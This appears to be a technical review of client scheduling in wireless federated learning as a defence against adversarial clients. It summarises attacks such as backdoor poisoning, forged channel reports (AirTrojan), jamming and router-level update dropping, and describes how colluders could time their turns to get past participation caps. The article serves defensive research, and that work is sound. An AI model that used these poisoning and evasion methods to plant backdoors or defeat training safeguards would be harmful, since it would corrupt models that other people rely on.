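# Fair Client Selection and Scheduling in Wireless Federated Learning as a Defence Against Adversarial Clients

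## How wireless federated learning works and how a client can dominate it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many devices, such as phones, sensors or vehicles. In each round, a central server sends the current model to some of these devices, called clients. Each client trains the model further on its own data and returns only the change, called its update. The server combines the updates into a new model and starts the next round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the name at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, partly with phone keyboards in mind. The best data for predicting someone's next word is what people actually type, but that includes passwords, and few people would want a company to store it.

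Over a wireless network, the server cannot collect an update from every client in every round because radio bandwidth is scarce. A scheduling rule picks which clients send updates, and those clients shape the model. Network engineers wrote these rules to save time, and later adjusted them so that devices with poor reception would not drop out of training. Some of these adjustments might also hold back a client that tries to corrupt the model, by limiting how often it sends updates. Whether they work depends on how the server incorporates each client's update into the shared model.

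### One round of federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues called their basic algorithm federated averaging. At the start of round *t* the server picks a random fraction of the *K* clients and sends each of them the current model $w_t$, which is a long list of numbers. Each chosen client then runs stochastic gradient descent: it takes a small batch of its own examples, nudges the numbers so as to reduce the error on that batch, and repeats, for one or more passes through its data. It uploads the result, $w_{t+1}^k$. The server averages what it receives and gives more weight to clients with more data:

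$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k\in S_t}p_k\,w_{t+1}^k,\qquad p_k=\frac{n_k}{\sum_{j\in S_t}n_j}$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients in the round, $n_k$ is the number of training examples on client *k*, and $p_k$ is that client's weight. Xia, Quek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Armed Bandit Based Client Scheduling for Federated Learning*, divide in this way by the total for the chosen clients only, so the weights add up to one whoever takes part. If $\Delta_k$ stands for the update, meaning the difference between the model a client returns and the model it received, the same formula reads

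$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\sum_{k\in S_t}p_k\,\Delta_k$$

and the model simply moves by the weighted average of the updates. When all clients hold equal amounts of data and the server chooses *N* of them, each weight is 1/*N*. That is the plain average which Mohammadi Amiri, Gündüz and colleagues (2020), in *Convergence of Update Aware Device Scheduling for Federated Learning*, use.

Averaging over more clients speeds up learning, up to a point. McMahan and colleagues split a set of handwritten digits among 100 clients so that most clients held only two of the ten digits, an extreme case of non-identical data. In one set-up, a small neural network needed 956 rounds to reach 99% accuracy with one client per round, and 206 with ten. Using twenty clients saved only six more rounds, though using all 100 cut the total to 97.

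### What the radio link changes

A server that picks a tenth of its clients to save effort could pick more, but a wireless server often cannot. *Scheduling Policies for Federated Learning in Wireless Networks* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) models a fixed band of spectrum divided into *N* channels, one per transmitting client, where *N* is smaller than *K*.

The channels also differ in quality. Signals weaken with distance (path loss), and they fluctuate from one round to the next as reflections add up or cancel (fading). Ozfatura, Zhao and Gündüz (2021), in *Fast Federated Edge Learning with Overlapped Communication and Computation*, use the standard formula for the resulting upload rate,

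$$R_k=\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{P_k|h_k|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $P_k$ is the client's transmit power, $h_k$ the state of its channel and $\sigma^2$ the noise at the server. An update of *Q* bits takes a time proportional to $Q/R_k$. They simulated 100 clients scattered within 500 metres of the server. With their figures for power, path loss and noise, and fading at its average level, a client 50 metres away uploads roughly a thousand times as fast as a client at the edge.

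Gaps of that size matter because the server has to wait for slow clients. In Xia and colleagues' model, a round lasts as long as its slowest client takes, up to a cut-off. Adding clients therefore tends to lengthen each round but reduce the number of rounds that training needs. *Joint Device Scheduling and Resource Allocation for Latency Constrained Wireless Federated Learning* (2020) reports that, within a fixed time budget, simple scheduling rules lost accuracy when they chose either too many clients or too few.

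### Four scheduling rules

Under random scheduling, the server draws *N* of the *K* clients at random in every round, each with probability *N*/*K*. The rule needs no information about the clients, but a draw may include very slow ones. Under round robin, the server divides the clients into groups of *N* and takes the groups in turn, so every client's participation rate (the fraction of rounds in which the server uses its update) is exactly *N*/*K*. With 100 clients and 20 places, the rate is 0.2, and no client's age, the number of rounds since its last turn, goes above five. Yang and colleagues call round robin the fairest of the rules they compare.

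Best-channel scheduling picks the *N* clients with the strongest channels at that moment. Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues note that it chooses all clients equally often in their model, where every client's channel has the same statistics. This is no longer true when clients are at different distances from the server. Ozfatura and colleagues, whose fastest rule always serves the client with the least upload time remaining, warn that clients close to the server "would dominate the training process".

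Proportional fair scheduling tries to keep the speed of best-channel selection without its bias. The server divides each client's current signal-to-noise ratio by that client's own long-run average and picks the *N* highest results. A distant client is therefore selected when its signal is unusually strong relative to its own average. If channels differ only in average strength, all clients are selected equally often over time. *Joint Device Scheduling and Resource Allocation*, however, uses the name for plain best-channel selection, which doesn't have this property.

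Yang and colleagues found that proportional fair scheduling needed the fewest rounds when the server could decode only strong signals, and that round robin did best when the server could also decode weak ones. Both channel-based rules require the server to know each client's radio conditions. If the server learns these from the client's own channel report, the client can forge the report.

### What a client's influence consists of

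Summing the second formula over a training run splits the model's total change into one contribution per client. The size of a client's contribution is at most the product of the number of rounds, the fraction of rounds in which the server chooses the client, the client's weight in those rounds, and the size of its updates.

If a server chooses 20 of 100 clients each round and all clients hold equal data, each chosen client has a weight of 1/20, or 5%, in that round's average. A client chosen every round therefore holds 5% of the total averaging weight over the run, five times the 1% it would hold if chosen at the equal rate of 0.2. The other 99 clients share the remaining 19 places and hold just under 1% each.

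Five is also the largest gain a client can get from favourable scheduling here, because it can at most take part in every round. In general the limit is *K*/*N*. The other two factors, the client's reported number of examples and the size of its update, have no such limit. The data never leave the device, so a server that weights clients by their number of examples must rely on the number each client reports. Plain averaging does not limit the size of an update either. The table shows the effect of exaggerating each factor in the example.

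| Client | Share of rounds | Weight in a round | Update size | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary client | 20% | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| Chosen every round | 100% | 5% | 1 | 5 |
| Claims ten times the data | 20% | 34% | 1 | 6.9 |
| Sends updates ten times as large | 20% | 5% | 10 | 10 |
| All of these together | 100% | 34% | 10 | 345 |

Of the factors in the table, selection rules directly change only a client's share of rounds. Even when all clients participate equally, a client that inflates both its data count and its updates can increase its influence by a factor of 69. A server that relies on scheduling for protection therefore also has to use fixed weights and limit the size of updates.

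Some selection rules tie how often a client is selected to the size of its updates. Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues test one that ranks clients by update size, on the reasoning that larger updates carry more information. Under that rule, a client that inflates its updates is also selected more often. Rules that prefer small updates can be exploited too. In *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning*, Németh, Lozano and colleagues (2022) point out that an attacker can train on its harmful task very slowly, so that its update is small and the server prefers it to honest ones.

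The product measures the size of a client's push on the model but not its direction. Honest clients with different data push in partly different directions, so much of their effect cancels. A client that pushes in the same direction every round, or a group that agrees on a direction, has more effect with 1% of the weight. However, honest clients train from the corrupted model in later rounds and may undo part of the damage. A client with 1% of the weight can therefore cause much more or much less than 1% of the harm.

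### Who dominates, and why

The most common kind of dominant client may well be an honest one with a good radio link. It follows the protocol and sends ordinary updates, but it sends them so often that the model fits its data too closely. Ozfatura and colleagues had this problem in mind. Equalising participation largely solves it, because an honest client's weight and update size are already normal.

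A selfish client wants a model that works well for itself, even if this harms others. *Competitive Advantage Attacks to Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023) studies such clients in a network without a central server, where they craft the models they share so that their own models outperform everyone else's. With a server, a selfish client could simply try to be selected for more rounds or claim to have more data.

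A malicious client sends whatever update serves its aim, and may collude with others. If the scheduler selects all 100 clients equally often, ten colluding clients hold 10% of the averaging weight. If it selects all ten in every round, they fill half the places and hold 50% of the weight.

### What "fair" means

In scheduling, fairness means that each client gets a fair share of participation. Xia and colleagues set a floor, requiring that the expected fraction of rounds that include client *k* be at least $c_k$ over the long run. The floors cannot add up to more than *N*, the number of places in a round, so with 100 clients and 20 places they average at most 0.2. Xia and colleagues suggest higher floors for clients with more data, in which case a client that overstated its data would gain rounds as well as weight. Ozfatura and colleagues use a cap, excluding any client whose participation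 rate has reached 0.3 or 0.4 until the rate falls again. *Conflict-Aware Client Selection for Multi-Server Federated Learning* (2026) scores a schedule by the average number of rounds per client divided by the standard deviation, a ratio that rises as participation evens out. The same scheduler then allocates bandwidth in order of channel quality, so clients that participate equally often can still get unequal bandwidth.

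Much of the literature uses "fairness" to mean something else. Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness*, distinguish equitable participation from similar performance across clients, and list several other meanings that concern rewards and waiting times. Even when participation is equal, the finished model can work badly for a client with rare data. Németh and colleagues describe the usual remedy for unequal accuracy, which is to give more weight to clients on which the model makes larger errors. This may improve accuracy, but a client could gain weight by exaggerating its error, so this kind of fairness can work against fairness as a defence.

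### Attacks and basic defences

Poisoning corrupts the model through bad updates or bad data. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, distinguish data poisoning, such as swapping the labels on training examples, from model poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training or the update directly. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. Gouissem, Chkirbene and Hamila (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey On Client Selections in Federated Learning*, define a targeted attack as one that degrades the model's performance on some inputs but not the rest.

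A backdoor makes the model err only on inputs the attacker chose. According to *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025), a typical backdoor makes the model give a particular output whenever a trigger is present, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. Accuracy on other inputs hardly changes, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

Norm clipping limits the size of each update by scaling down any that exceed a set length, without changing their direction. An attacker can still send updates of exactly the permitted length. In the experiments in *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), one such client among 20 planted a backdoor that worked about 90% of the time, while the model kept about 88% accuracy on normal images. A limit tight enough to stop the attack reduced accuracy too much.

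Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of outliers. The simplest example is the median, applied to each number in the model separately. One extreme value among twenty can shift an average by any amount but barely moves a median. Such rules assume that honest updates resemble each other. Non-identical data break that assumption, as *FedReason* (2026) notes, and the server may then discard useful honest updates. The rules' guarantees also fail in a malicious majority round, when at least half of the chosen clients are malicious. Attackers can also get past these rules by taking part repeatedly. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, found that medians and trimmed means coped better with one oversized update than with such attackers.

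## How selecting clients by channel quality can be exploited

Servers favour clients with strong channels because slow uploads delay the round. Ul Abrar and Michelusi (2025), in *Biased Federated Learning under Wireless Heterogeneity*, add that giving every device equal weight also makes the combined update noisier. They give better-placed devices more than an equal share of the weight, in fixed amounts calculated before training. In their simulations, this trained models faster than the schemes they compared it with.

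Plain best-channel selection does not limit how unevenly clients take part. Ozfatura and colleagues assume that signal loss grows by 37.6 decibels with every tenfold increase in distance, so a client 100 metres from the server has, on average, a signal about 180 times as strong as one 400 metres away. Fading varies both signals, but the distant client's is stronger in only about one round in 185. If 100 clients are spread evenly within 500 metres of the server and it picks the 20 strongest signals each round, the client at 100 metres takes part in about 95% of rounds and the client at 400 metres in well under 1%, compared with 20% each if all clients took part equally.

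All of this happens when every client is honest. An attacker near the server gets almost the whole fivefold gain in influence without lying, while a more distant one has to make its channel look better than it is.

### AirTrojan

In *Adversarial Attacks on Federated Learning Revisited* (2024), Lyu, Li and colleagues studied an attack they named AirTrojan, in which attackers falsify their channel reports.

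The simulation had 100 clients and a base station with several antennas, which can serve several clients at once if their signals do not interfere much. The server selects clients one at a time, each time adding the one that most increases the total transmission rate, subject to a limit on interference. Clients send their channel reports unencrypted, so an attacker can read everyone else's before it sends its own.

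An attacker can exploit false channel reports in two ways. In displacement, the attacker reports a better channel than that of an honest client the server would have chosen, and takes that client's place. In collusion, the attacker's false report makes competitors look worse, so an accomplice who reports honestly moves up the ranking.

Displacement worked in all 10,000 selection runs, whether the server chose 10, 15 or 20 clients and even when the attacker started at the bottom of the ranking. The success of collusion depended on the accomplice's starting rank. With ten places, it succeeded every time for an accomplice ranked around 20th, 80% of the time at rank 40, 64% at rank 60, 11% at rank 80 and under 1% at rank 100. Doubling the number of places raised the success rate at rank 80 only to 14%. The displacement result matters more for defence, because members of a colluding group don't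 need to raise each other's rank if each can get selected through its own forgery.

Lyu and colleagues then combined the forgery with poisoning. One of their attacks was a backdoor whose trigger is a natural feature of the input, such as a colour, rather than an added pattern. They measured how often the finished model gave the attacker's chosen answer on triggered inputs, under seven ways of combining updates. Besides the plain average, the median and the trimmed mean (which discards the extremes before averaging), they tested four others:

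- Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours.
- Multi-Krum averages several such updates.
- Bulyan combines selection of this kind with trimming.
- FLTrust weights each update by its similarity to one that the server computes from a small clean dataset of its own.

The table gives the backdoor's success rate, in per cent, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

| Aggregation rule | One attacker in every round | Two attackers, honest reports | Two attackers, forging to displace | Two attackers, forging to lift accomplices |
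|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.3 | 15.6 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| Krum | 99.3 | 9.8 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 99.2 | 6.8 | 98.9 | 99.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 96.3 | 6.6 | 96.6 | 96.8 |
| Median | 97.6 | 10.1 | 97.2 | 97.4 |
| Bulyan | 92.5 | 9.9 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| FLTrust | 91.6 | 2.3 | 94.6 | 97.2 |

Changing the aggregation rule made little difference. When attackers forged their reports, the backdoor succeeded more than 92% of the time even under the best rule. Its success rate stayed below 16% under every rule, including the plain average, when reports were honest. The pattern was the same on two other image datasets, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs).

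Some of the aggregation rules worked against untargeted poisoning. Under an attack designed to defeat Krum, forged channel reports cut the plain average's accuracy on MNIST from 92% to about 15%, while the median stayed at about 96%. Bulyan and FLTrust also mostly kept their accuracy. Lyu and colleagues list Multi-Krum among the workable defences too, but in their own Fashion-MNIST results its accuracy fell from 75% with honest reports to 32% when attackers raised their accomplices' chances of selection.

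In the table, the backdoor failed under honest channel-based selection only because the attackers rarely took part. The simulation gave every client's channel the same average strength, so ranking clients by channel was effectively random selection. If the server has ten places and the channels change from round to round, each attacker takes part in about 10% of rounds, and about one round in five contains at least one attacker. In a real cell, clients are at different distances from the server, so an attacker near the server would take part in most rounds even if it reported its channel truthfully, and its results should look more like the table's outer columns.

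The experiments were also limited because all clients held random samples of the same data. This is the easiest case for robust aggregation, and it hides the harm that displacing clients does by itself. Lyu and colleagues found that forging reports without poisoning left the model's accuracy unchanged, as one would expect when the displaced client's data resemble everyone else's. Their poisoning tests covered only attackers that took part rarely or almost always, so the results do not show how often an attacker must participate before a backdoor takes hold. Lyu and colleagues also did not test a participation cap, which would directly limit the extra participation an attacker gains by forging reports.

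### Earlier attacks on phone and Wi-Fi networks

Mobile networks had the same weakness long before federated learning. Phones report their signal quality so that the base station can serve each one when its signal is good. Racic, Ma and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Opportunistic Scheduling in Cellular Data Networks*, simulated 3G cells with 50 users and found that five rogue devices could take up to 90% of the time slots. One of the schedulers they exploited was proportional fair, which is meant to even out access. It compares each user's signal with that user's own average, which is fair only if the reported signal is true.

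In *Vulnerability and Protection of Channel State Information in Multiuser MIMO Networks* (2014), Tung, Han and colleagues forged channel reports on real radios to exploit the way a multi-antenna access point divides power among the clients it is serving. A lying client gained about 20% in capacity at the others' expense.

*MUSTER*, by Hou, Bi and colleagues, studied attacks on user selection in a Wi-Fi network where 18 users competed for four places in each transmission. Manufacturers keep their selection algorithms secret, but this gave little protection. A neural network trained on 10,000 eavesdropped sets of channel reports and the resulting selections predicted the selected group with about 98.6% accuracy. In typical runs, forged reports cut a victim's share of transmissions from 20% to 0.5% and raised an accomplice's from 23% to 93%, compared with a fair share of about 22%.

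A fairness term in the scheduler weakened both attacks. At the strongest setting that Hou and colleagues tried, the accomplice's share rose only from about 21% to about 32%, and the victim kept more than half of its original places. They suggest that the term works because each place a user gets lowers its priority for later ones. The scheduler counts these places itself, so a false channel report cannot change the count, but a user that returns under a new identity starts again from zero. Fairness also reduced throughput on this network. Strict rotation, which ignores interference between users, lost more than 55% of the achievable throughput on average.

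These were ordinary data networks with no model in training, so they cannot show how the extra places would affect a learned model. They do show that forged reports work outside a simulation, and that a base station limits what a forger gains by keeping its own record.

### Removing honest clients

An attacker can also change which clients shape the model by jamming other clients' transmissions. Shi and Sagduyu (2022), in *Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks*, simulated ten radio sensors that jointly trained a model to tell two kinds of signal apart. Without interference, the model reached 94.4% accuracy after 100 rounds. They then jammed one sensor at a time in every round.

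Blocking a sensor's upload did the most damage when that sensor's own model was the least accurate, probably because its data was unlike the other sensors' data. Accuracy then fell to 84.8%. Blocking the download to a sensor could do much more harm, reducing accuracy to 63.1% in the worst case. A sensor that never receives the new shared model keeps training its old one, and the server keeps averaging the result into everyone's model. Averaged over the ten sensors, a blocked upload reduced accuracy by about 3 percentage points and a blocked download by about 9, but the damage depended heavily on the target, and for some sensors a blocked download did not reduce accuracy at all.

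The server could probably avoid the larger loss by accepting updates only from clients that have confirmed receipt of the current model. A blocked download would then have the same effect as a blocked upload, and the worst case in this experiment should be 84.8% instead of 63.1%. Shi and Sagduyu did not test this change.

Unlike a jammer, an attacker who controls a router does not have to be near the targets. *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who drops the traffic of chosen clients to make the model fail on one class of inputs. In its text-classification task, 15 of 60 clients held examples of the target class, and the server picked ten clients at random each round. By comparing successive versions of the shared model, the attacker worked out which clients were probably teaching it that class. Dropping the updates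 of five of them cut accuracy on the class from 87% to 17%. When the traffic was encrypted, accuracy still fell to 22%, because the attacker could see which clients took part and get the shared model by joining as a client.

Accuracy over all classes fell by only about 1% on average with encrypted traffic, so a server that monitors overall accuracy would probably miss the attack. Which clients the attacker drops matters more than how many. In a comparison on another class of the same task, dropping five clients at random left accuracy almost unchanged, at 54% compared with 53% without an attack. *DIST-FL* (2026) describes the same kind of failure when the manipulation happens on the server's side. Excluding the 25 of 75 clients that held pictures of trucks produced a model that recognised trucks poorly.

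Random selection does not prevent this attack, since the attacker acts after the server selects clients. Forged channel reports could have a similar effect without any jamming. If a few clients hold all the examples of some class, an attacker that can displace any honest client can keep those clients out of training.

Severi and colleagues propose a defence that they call UpSampling. The server identifies helpful clients in much the same way as the attacker does, by testing whether the model improves on the target class when a client takes part, and then draws those clients more often. With *n* clients, $k$ of them identified as helpful, and a boost factor λ, the chance that a single draw picks a given client is

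$$p_{\text{helpful}}=\frac{\lambda}{n},\qquad p_{\text{other}}=\frac{n-k\lambda}{n(n-k)}$$

They set λ to 2. If the server identifies 15 of 60 clients as helpful and draws ten per round, each helpful client takes part in about a third of rounds and every other client in about a ninth. Under equal sampling, each client would take part in a sixth of rounds.

In the text task, UpSampling raised accuracy on the target class from 17% to 96%, above the 87% measured before the attack, because the class had been under-represented even then. When five malicious clients added poisoned updates to the dropping attack, accuracy on the class fell to zero. Norm clipping alone left it at zero and UpSampling alone raised it to only 3%, but the two together raised it to 94%. On handwritten digits, with only nine of 100 clients holding the target class, the combined attack cut accuracy from 92% to zero, and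 the two defences together restored it to only 30% when the attacker could read individual updates.

The defence requires the server to hold examples of the class it protects, so someone has to guess in advance which classes an attacker might target. It also needs some clients with data from that class to remain reachable. Because it lets some clients participate three times as much as others, a malicious client could earn extra participation by helping with the target class for a while, then misuse it. Reputation scores have the same problem.

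### Loss, speed and other self-reported criteria

Channel quality is one of the values that servers request from clients. Németh and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which the server requests a value from every client, each client computes it from its own information, and the server selects clients based on the answers. They warn that selection "opens a new vulnerability", since malicious clients can change their behaviour or data to look more attractive.

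Loss, the size of the model's errors on a client's data, is a common criterion for selecting clients. *Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2020) proposes Power-of-Choice, in which the server draws a random set of candidates, asks each for its loss, and keeps those with the highest, because the model can improve most on their data. Németh and colleagues report that Power-of-Choice needed half as many rounds as random selection to reach 60% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST. The server cannot check reported losses, just as it cannot check reported data counts, so a client can claim a high loss every time.

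The random first draw limits the effect of such a lie. Suppose that 100 clients hold equal amounts of data and the server draws 40 candidates, then keeps 20. A client that always claims the highest loss takes part whenever it is a candidate, which is in 40% of rounds instead of 20%. If the server asked all 100 clients, the same lie would get the client selected in every round. One variant of the method avoids the extra exchange by using the loss that each client sent with its last update, and treats clients that have never taken part as having infinite loss. The server therefore ranks new clients first, which favours anyone who can keep appearing as a new client.

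*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) proposes a defence against poisoning that itself relies on losses reported by clients. The server selects the clients with the highest reported loss, then uses the average reported loss to judge whether an attack has damaged the model, and cancels the round if it has. A client that exaggerates its loss might therefore get selected or cause the server to cancel a good round, and several colluding clients might hide real damage by understating their losses.

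A client's speed is easier to check than its channel quality. Németh and colleagues describe FedCS, in which each client estimates how long its round will take and the server picks only clients whose estimates are below a threshold. A slow client can claim to be fast, but the server will see its update arrive late and can disregard its next estimate. This check fails only when a client is fast because it skipped the training.

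Some over-the-air schemes let each client decide whether to transmit. In one of Ul Abrar and Michelusi's designs, each device compares its own channel with a threshold and stays silent if the channel is too weak. The other devices transmit at the same time, and their signals add up in the air to give the server the combined update. A dishonest device could ignore the threshold and transmit in every round, and the server would have trouble noticing because it receives only the sum.

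### Protecting channel reports

Encrypting the channel reports stops attackers from reading those of their competitors. AirTrojan and the attacks in *MUSTER* both rely on reading them, so encryption should make these attacks much harder. It does not stop a client from lying about its own channel. Encryption also adds delay. Hou and colleagues cite research in which a 200-millisecond delay in channel feedback halved the throughput of a multi-antenna network, because the channel had changed by then. Tung and colleagues add that encryption requires exchanging keys and modifying every client as well as the access point.

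Tung and colleagues designed an alternative, CSIsec, that requires no changes to clients. An access point normally transmits a known test sequence, and each client estimates its channel from the sequence it receives. Under CSIsec, the access point secretly changes the sequence each time, so clients report a distorted channel that only the access point can correct, and an eavesdropper learns little from the reports. This lowered the signal-to-noise ratio by about one decibel, equivalent to losing roughly a fifth of the signal power.

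CSIsec cannot detect a client that scales up its report, and Tung and colleagues argue that no check based only on a client's own feedback can. They suggest that the access point instead switch at random between two ways of allocating power, so that a client gains nothing on average by lying. This may deter a selfish client that wants more capacity, but a malicious client wants a place in the round and has no reason to care about losing some capacity.

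A more direct test compares the report with something the base station measures for itself. Hou and colleagues use the fact that a radio channel is nearly the same in both directions. The base station estimates the channel from the client's own transmissions and divides the reported value by the measured one, separately for each of its antennas. Differences in hardware multiply all these ratios by a common factor, so the ratios from an honest report should be almost equal. If $r_n$ is the ratio at antenna *n* of *M*, and $\bar r$ is the average ratio, the test statistic is

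$$\delta=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{n=1}^{M}\left|r_n-\bar r\right|^2$$

and the base station rejects a report when δ exceeds a threshold. In Wi-Fi experiments with four antennas, the check caught 99.32% of forged reports and wrongly rejected 0.05% of honest ones. With 100 clients reporting in every round, that would mean about one false rejection every 20 rounds. The test used 1,000 pairs of reports and measurements, which is a small sample for estimating so low an error rate.

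The check adds little work, but because it tolerates hardware differences, it can miss some exaggerated reports. A client that exaggerates its channel by the same factor at every antenna multiplies every ratio equally, and δ stays small if the exaggeration is modest. CSIsec also misses this kind of false report. To catch it, the base station would also have to compare the overall strength of the reported and measured channels, which requires knowing each device's hardware factor. Lyu and colleagues mention the consistency check as a possible countermeasure to AirTrojan, but they did not test it in federated learning.

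A server may not need clients to report their channel quality. The slow step in a round is usually the upload, and the server's base station can measure the upload channel directly from the signals it receives. Clients have to report mainly because the base station cannot observe how well its own transmissions reach them. A scheduler that ranked clients only by upload measurements would leave much less room for false reports, though a client could still make its channel look better by sending its test signal above the agreed power.

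Even with perfect measurement, a malicious client 100 metres from the server would pass all these checks and take part in about 95% of rounds because its channel is strong. Preventing this requires limiting each client's participation regardless of its channel quality.

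## The case for limiting how often each client takes part

A server can stop a well-placed client from taking part in 95% of rounds by recording whose updates it has used and passing over any client that has already had more than its share. The strongest argument for doing this is that an attacker has to keep submitting harmful updates to steer the model, because honest clients can undo some of the damage in later rounds. A client that the server seldom chooses cannot keep doing that for long.

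A limit on how often each client takes part doesn't require the server to detect attackers by judging whether updates are honest, which is difficult when clients hold non-identical data. The server can enforce the limit even when cryptography lets it see only the sum of a round's updates, because it still knows which clients it chose. An attacker gains nothing by behaving well for a while, since the limit is the same for everyone. An honest client that reaches the limit loses a few turns, whereas a server that wrongly bans a client loses all of that client's data.

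Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) argue explicitly in *FairEquityFL*, a selection scheme for connected vehicles, that malicious clients cannot bias the model because they do not take part often enough. Most other designers of participation limits wanted instead to stop honest clients with fast connections from crowding out the rest, and did not test their rules against attackers. That these rules would also restrain attackers is an inference from how they work.

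### From the fastest client to a participation cap

Ozfatura, Zhao and Gündüz built three schedulers, each correcting a fault in the one before. In their system, the server broadcasts the model, and each client starts training as soon as it receives the model. Clients that finish training join a pool of clients ready to upload. Only one client uploads at a time, and the round ends when *N* clients have uploaded.

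The simplest scheduler, called MRTP (minimum remaining time-based policy), always gives the channel to the client that can finish soonest:

$$k^*=\arg\min_{k\in C(t)}\frac{Q_k(t)}{R_k}$$

Here $C(t)$ is the pool at time *t*, $Q_k(t)$ is the number of bits that client *k* still has to upload, and $R_k$ is its upload rate. The server reschedules whenever the pool changes, so a newly ready client with a shorter upload can interrupt the current upload. This makes each round fast, but the server selects nearby clients almost every time. In Ozfatura and colleagues' simulation, the model eventually stopped converging because the clients held different data.

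The age-aware version, A-MRTP, gives neglected clients more priority. A client's age returns to one when the server schedules it and otherwise grows by one each round:

$$a_{k,n+1}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the server schedules client } k \text{ in round } n\\ a_{k,n}+1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Under A-MRTP, the server fills a fraction α of the *N* places with the clients that have the shortest remaining upload. It gives the rest to the clients with the smallest remaining upload time divided by age, $Q_k(t)/(R_k\,a_{k,n})$. A client whose upload takes ten times as long needs ten times the age to get the same priority. If channels are steady, a client's participation in the age-based places is roughly proportional to its upload rate, so distance from the server still matters a great deal. A-MRTP also doesn't limit how often a client can take part. In the tests α was 0.7 or 0.9, so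 14 or 18 of the 20 places went to the fastest clients, and the same client could take one of them every time.

The third version, OF-MRTP (opportunistic fair MRTP), adds a ceiling. It uses two more quantities for each client:

$$f_{k,n}=\frac{l_k(n)}{n-1},\qquad \gamma_{k,n}=\frac{R_k(n)}{\bar R_k}$$

The participation rate $f_{k,n}$ is the number of rounds the client has taken part in so far, $l_k(n)$, divided by the number of rounds completed. The relative rate $\gamma_{k,n}$ compares the client's current upload rate with its own long-run average $\bar R_k$, as proportional fair scheduling does. The server then fills the round in two steps:

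1. It gives a fraction α of the places to the clients with the shortest remaining uploads, considering only those with $f_{k,n}<f_{\max}$.
2. It gives each remaining place to the client with the highest relative rate, considering only those that are below the cap, have an age above a threshold $a_{th}$ and have a relative rate above a minimum $\gamma_{\min}$. If no client meets all these conditions, the place goes to the fastest client below the cap.

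The cap $f_{\max}$ is the only condition that applies to every place. The age threshold often leaves places unfilled. With a threshold of 10, a client cannot win a second-step place until the eleventh round after its last turn, so 100 clients can fill only about nine such places per round. At α = 0.25 there are 15 second-step places, so at least six go back to the fastest clients below the cap. Together with the five first-step places, these make up more than half of each round's places, and only the cap stops a client near the server from taking one of them every round.

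### What a cap does to one client and to ten

When 100 clients with equal data compete for 20 places per round, a client chosen every time holds 5% of the total weight. If each client can take part in at most 30% of rounds, that share falls to 1.5%. In general, *c* clients under a participation cap *f* hold at most $cf/N$ of the total weight, where *N* is the number of places per round. The cap therefore reduces the maximum share of ten colluding clients from 50% to 15%.

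| Rule | One client's largest share of the run | Ten colluders' largest share of the run | Rounds in which ten colluders can fill half the places |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| Cap of 0.4 | 2% | 20% | 40% |
| Cap of 0.3 | 1.5% | 15% | 30% |
| Cap of 0.2 | 1% | 10% | 20% |

The cap cannot go below 0.2, because 100 clients could then no longer fill 20 places. At 0.2, every client takes part equally often. A cap can therefore remove the extra influence that a group gains from favourable scheduling, but it cannot reduce the group's participation below its share of the population.

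The last column of the table shows a more serious weakness. A cap limits each client's average participation over many rounds, but not how many colluders the server accepts in any one round. If all ten take part in the same round, they fill half of it, which makes it a malicious majority round, and the guarantees of robust aggregation no longer hold. They can do this in 30% of rounds and skip the rest without exceeding the cap of 0.3.

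OF-MRTP makes the problem worse by calculating the participation rate over all the rounds so far, which lets a client that stays away save up turns for later. In a run of 5,000 rounds, the length that Ozfatura and colleagues used, a cap of 0.3 allows each client 1,500 rounds. A client that stays away for the first 3,500 can take part in all of the last 1,500. If the server reserves half its places for the fastest clients, ten colluders near the server could fill half of every round from then until training ends. Their total share would still be 15%, but all of it would fall at the end of training, leaving honest clients no later rounds in which to undo the damage. The age threshold would not stop them, because it does not apply to the reserved places.

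A server can prevent this by calculating the rate over a recent window of rounds, or by imposing a minimum gap between a client's turns. A gap of four rounds limits a client to a quarter of the rounds in any stretch of training, including the final stretch. With 100 clients and 20 places per round, the gap can be at most five rounds if every place is to be filled.

Even with a minimum gap, colluders could take part together every fourth or fifth round. They can time this only if they can influence when the scheduler selects them, for example through their channel reports. If the server draws at random from clients below the cap and past the gap, colluders cannot choose their round, though some draws will still include several of them by chance.

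### Other rules that limit repeated selection

The vehicle scheme by Islam and colleagues combines several of these limits. Each client has a maximum number of turns for the whole run and a minimum gap between turns. The server automatically includes any client it has not selected for a set number of rounds, unless that client has used up its turns. It also limits how many clients can enter this way in one round, which makes it harder for a group to enter the same round together. The server fills the remaining places at random from the clients that have waited out the minimum gap.

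On paper, this scheme is the best protected of the fairness schedulers against both saved-up turns and coordinated arrival, but the experiments did not test its participation limits against attackers. Islam and colleagues measured how well the whole scheme learned to recognise handwriting and checked that it suspended clients whose participation coincided with a sharp fall in accuracy. Suspending those clients is a form of detection, so the check does not show what the limits achieve alone.

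*Oort* (2020) describes an earlier selection system, also called Oort, that accounts for dishonest clients. Oort favours clients with many examples and high loss, adjusted for speed, so a client can improve its chances of selection by exaggerating its loss. To protect against this, the server stops favouring a client after choosing it more than ten times, caps the highest scores at about the 95th percentile, and draws at random among high-scoring clients, so that even the top score does not guarantee a place.

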